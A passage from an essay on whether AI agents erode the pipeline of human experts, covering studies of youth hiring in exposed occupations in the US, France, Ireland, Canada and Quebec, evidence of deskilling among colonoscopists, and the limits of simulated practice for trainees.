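Whether 810 experts are too few depends on how many judges the profession still needs. With an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and no growth in demand, 37 people could deliver what a hundred used to. The profession would need 370 experts, so 810 would be far too many. But if the intake fell by 80%, only 200 experts would be left, and the profession could not fix that shortage quickly because training takes ten years. The delay might be shorter if a working grasp of a field brings most of the benefit, as the Claude Code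 data suggest.

### What the hiring data show

The 19% comes from the most detailed study of young workers so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month in American payroll records up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do and split them into five groups. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown about 10% in the other three. Had it kept pace, it would have been higher, and the shortfall is

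$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 19\%$$

About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. The shortfall had been 15% a year earlier. It came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The details fit the idea of a missing junior loop fairly well. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Young workers lost ground in work that relies on textbook knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in work that relies on knowledge gained in practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating the "checkable, process-intensive tasks" that used to justify hiring beginners. If so, AI is taking over the easily checked work on which people used to learn to judge results.

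They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms.

French data look similar at first. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) puts the fall in junior hires in office jobs at 28%.

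But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively did not employ significantly fewer people in total than other firms. After a 28% fall in hiring, a firm would still have as many beginners if they stayed 39% longer on average. The missing junior loop breaks only if fewer people gain experience, and a count of new contracts doesn't measure that.

An Irish government report also found that firms had adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people, without displacing existing staff, according to Gizmodo. The main counterexample is Canada, where a Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

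The Institut du Québec (2026) attributes weak employment in Quebec's most AI-vulnerable jobs to higher interest rates and, more recently, trade tensions. Employment in those jobs usually weakens more in a slowdown, as it did during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. France's Treasury, the DG Trésor, says some firms use AI as a pretext for redundancies they would have made anyway.

All these studies count jobs and contracts, so none of them measures learning. A beginner who still gets hired might learn less because an agent does the routine work, or might learn faster by handling harder cases sooner. Employment data would look the same either way.

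### Skills that fade, and practice that might replace them

Experts can lose skills as well. Budzyń and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

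The doctors were experienced, so the result suggests that even an expert's judgement may not last. The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's, because patients or workloads may have changed between the two periods. It also covers only a few months and one visual skill, and other kinds of expertise, such as a lawyer's knowledge of contracts, may fade more slowly.

A firm could protect its experts' skills by having them do some tasks without AI. Suppose the agent never fails, and experts do one task in ten themselves and review the other nine. With GDPval's times, they would spend about 139 minutes per task on average, so the maximum speedup would drop from 3.7 times to 2.9. An agent that fails one time in ten already provides this practice, because the expert has to redo the failed tasks. As agents improve, firms would have to set aside tasks for practice, which would look like waste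 in their accounts.

Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice to solve part of the problem. AI can generate cases for beginners, help them discover what they are good at, and shorten the time to mastery. Breast screening shows why this could work. A trainee could read 1,000 archived scans, half of them with cancer, and get the answer after each one instead of up to two years later. The trainee would see more cancers than in 100,000 routine scans.

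Simulated practice would teach trainees what cancer looks like, but not necessarily how to stay alert when it is rare. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues already knew what to look for and still missed many cancers in their daily work. Trainees would therefore also need to practice on long runs of healthy scans, which would use up much of the time that simulation saves.

Practice on past cases with trusted answers also works best where experts' skill is easiest to replace, because a large archive of such cases can also train an automated judge. Where no such archive exists, as with most legal advice, a trainee can still practise on invented disputes. The feedback then comes from a senior lawyer or an AI system, so the trainee learns to reach the same verdicts as the teacher, even when those verdicts are wrong.
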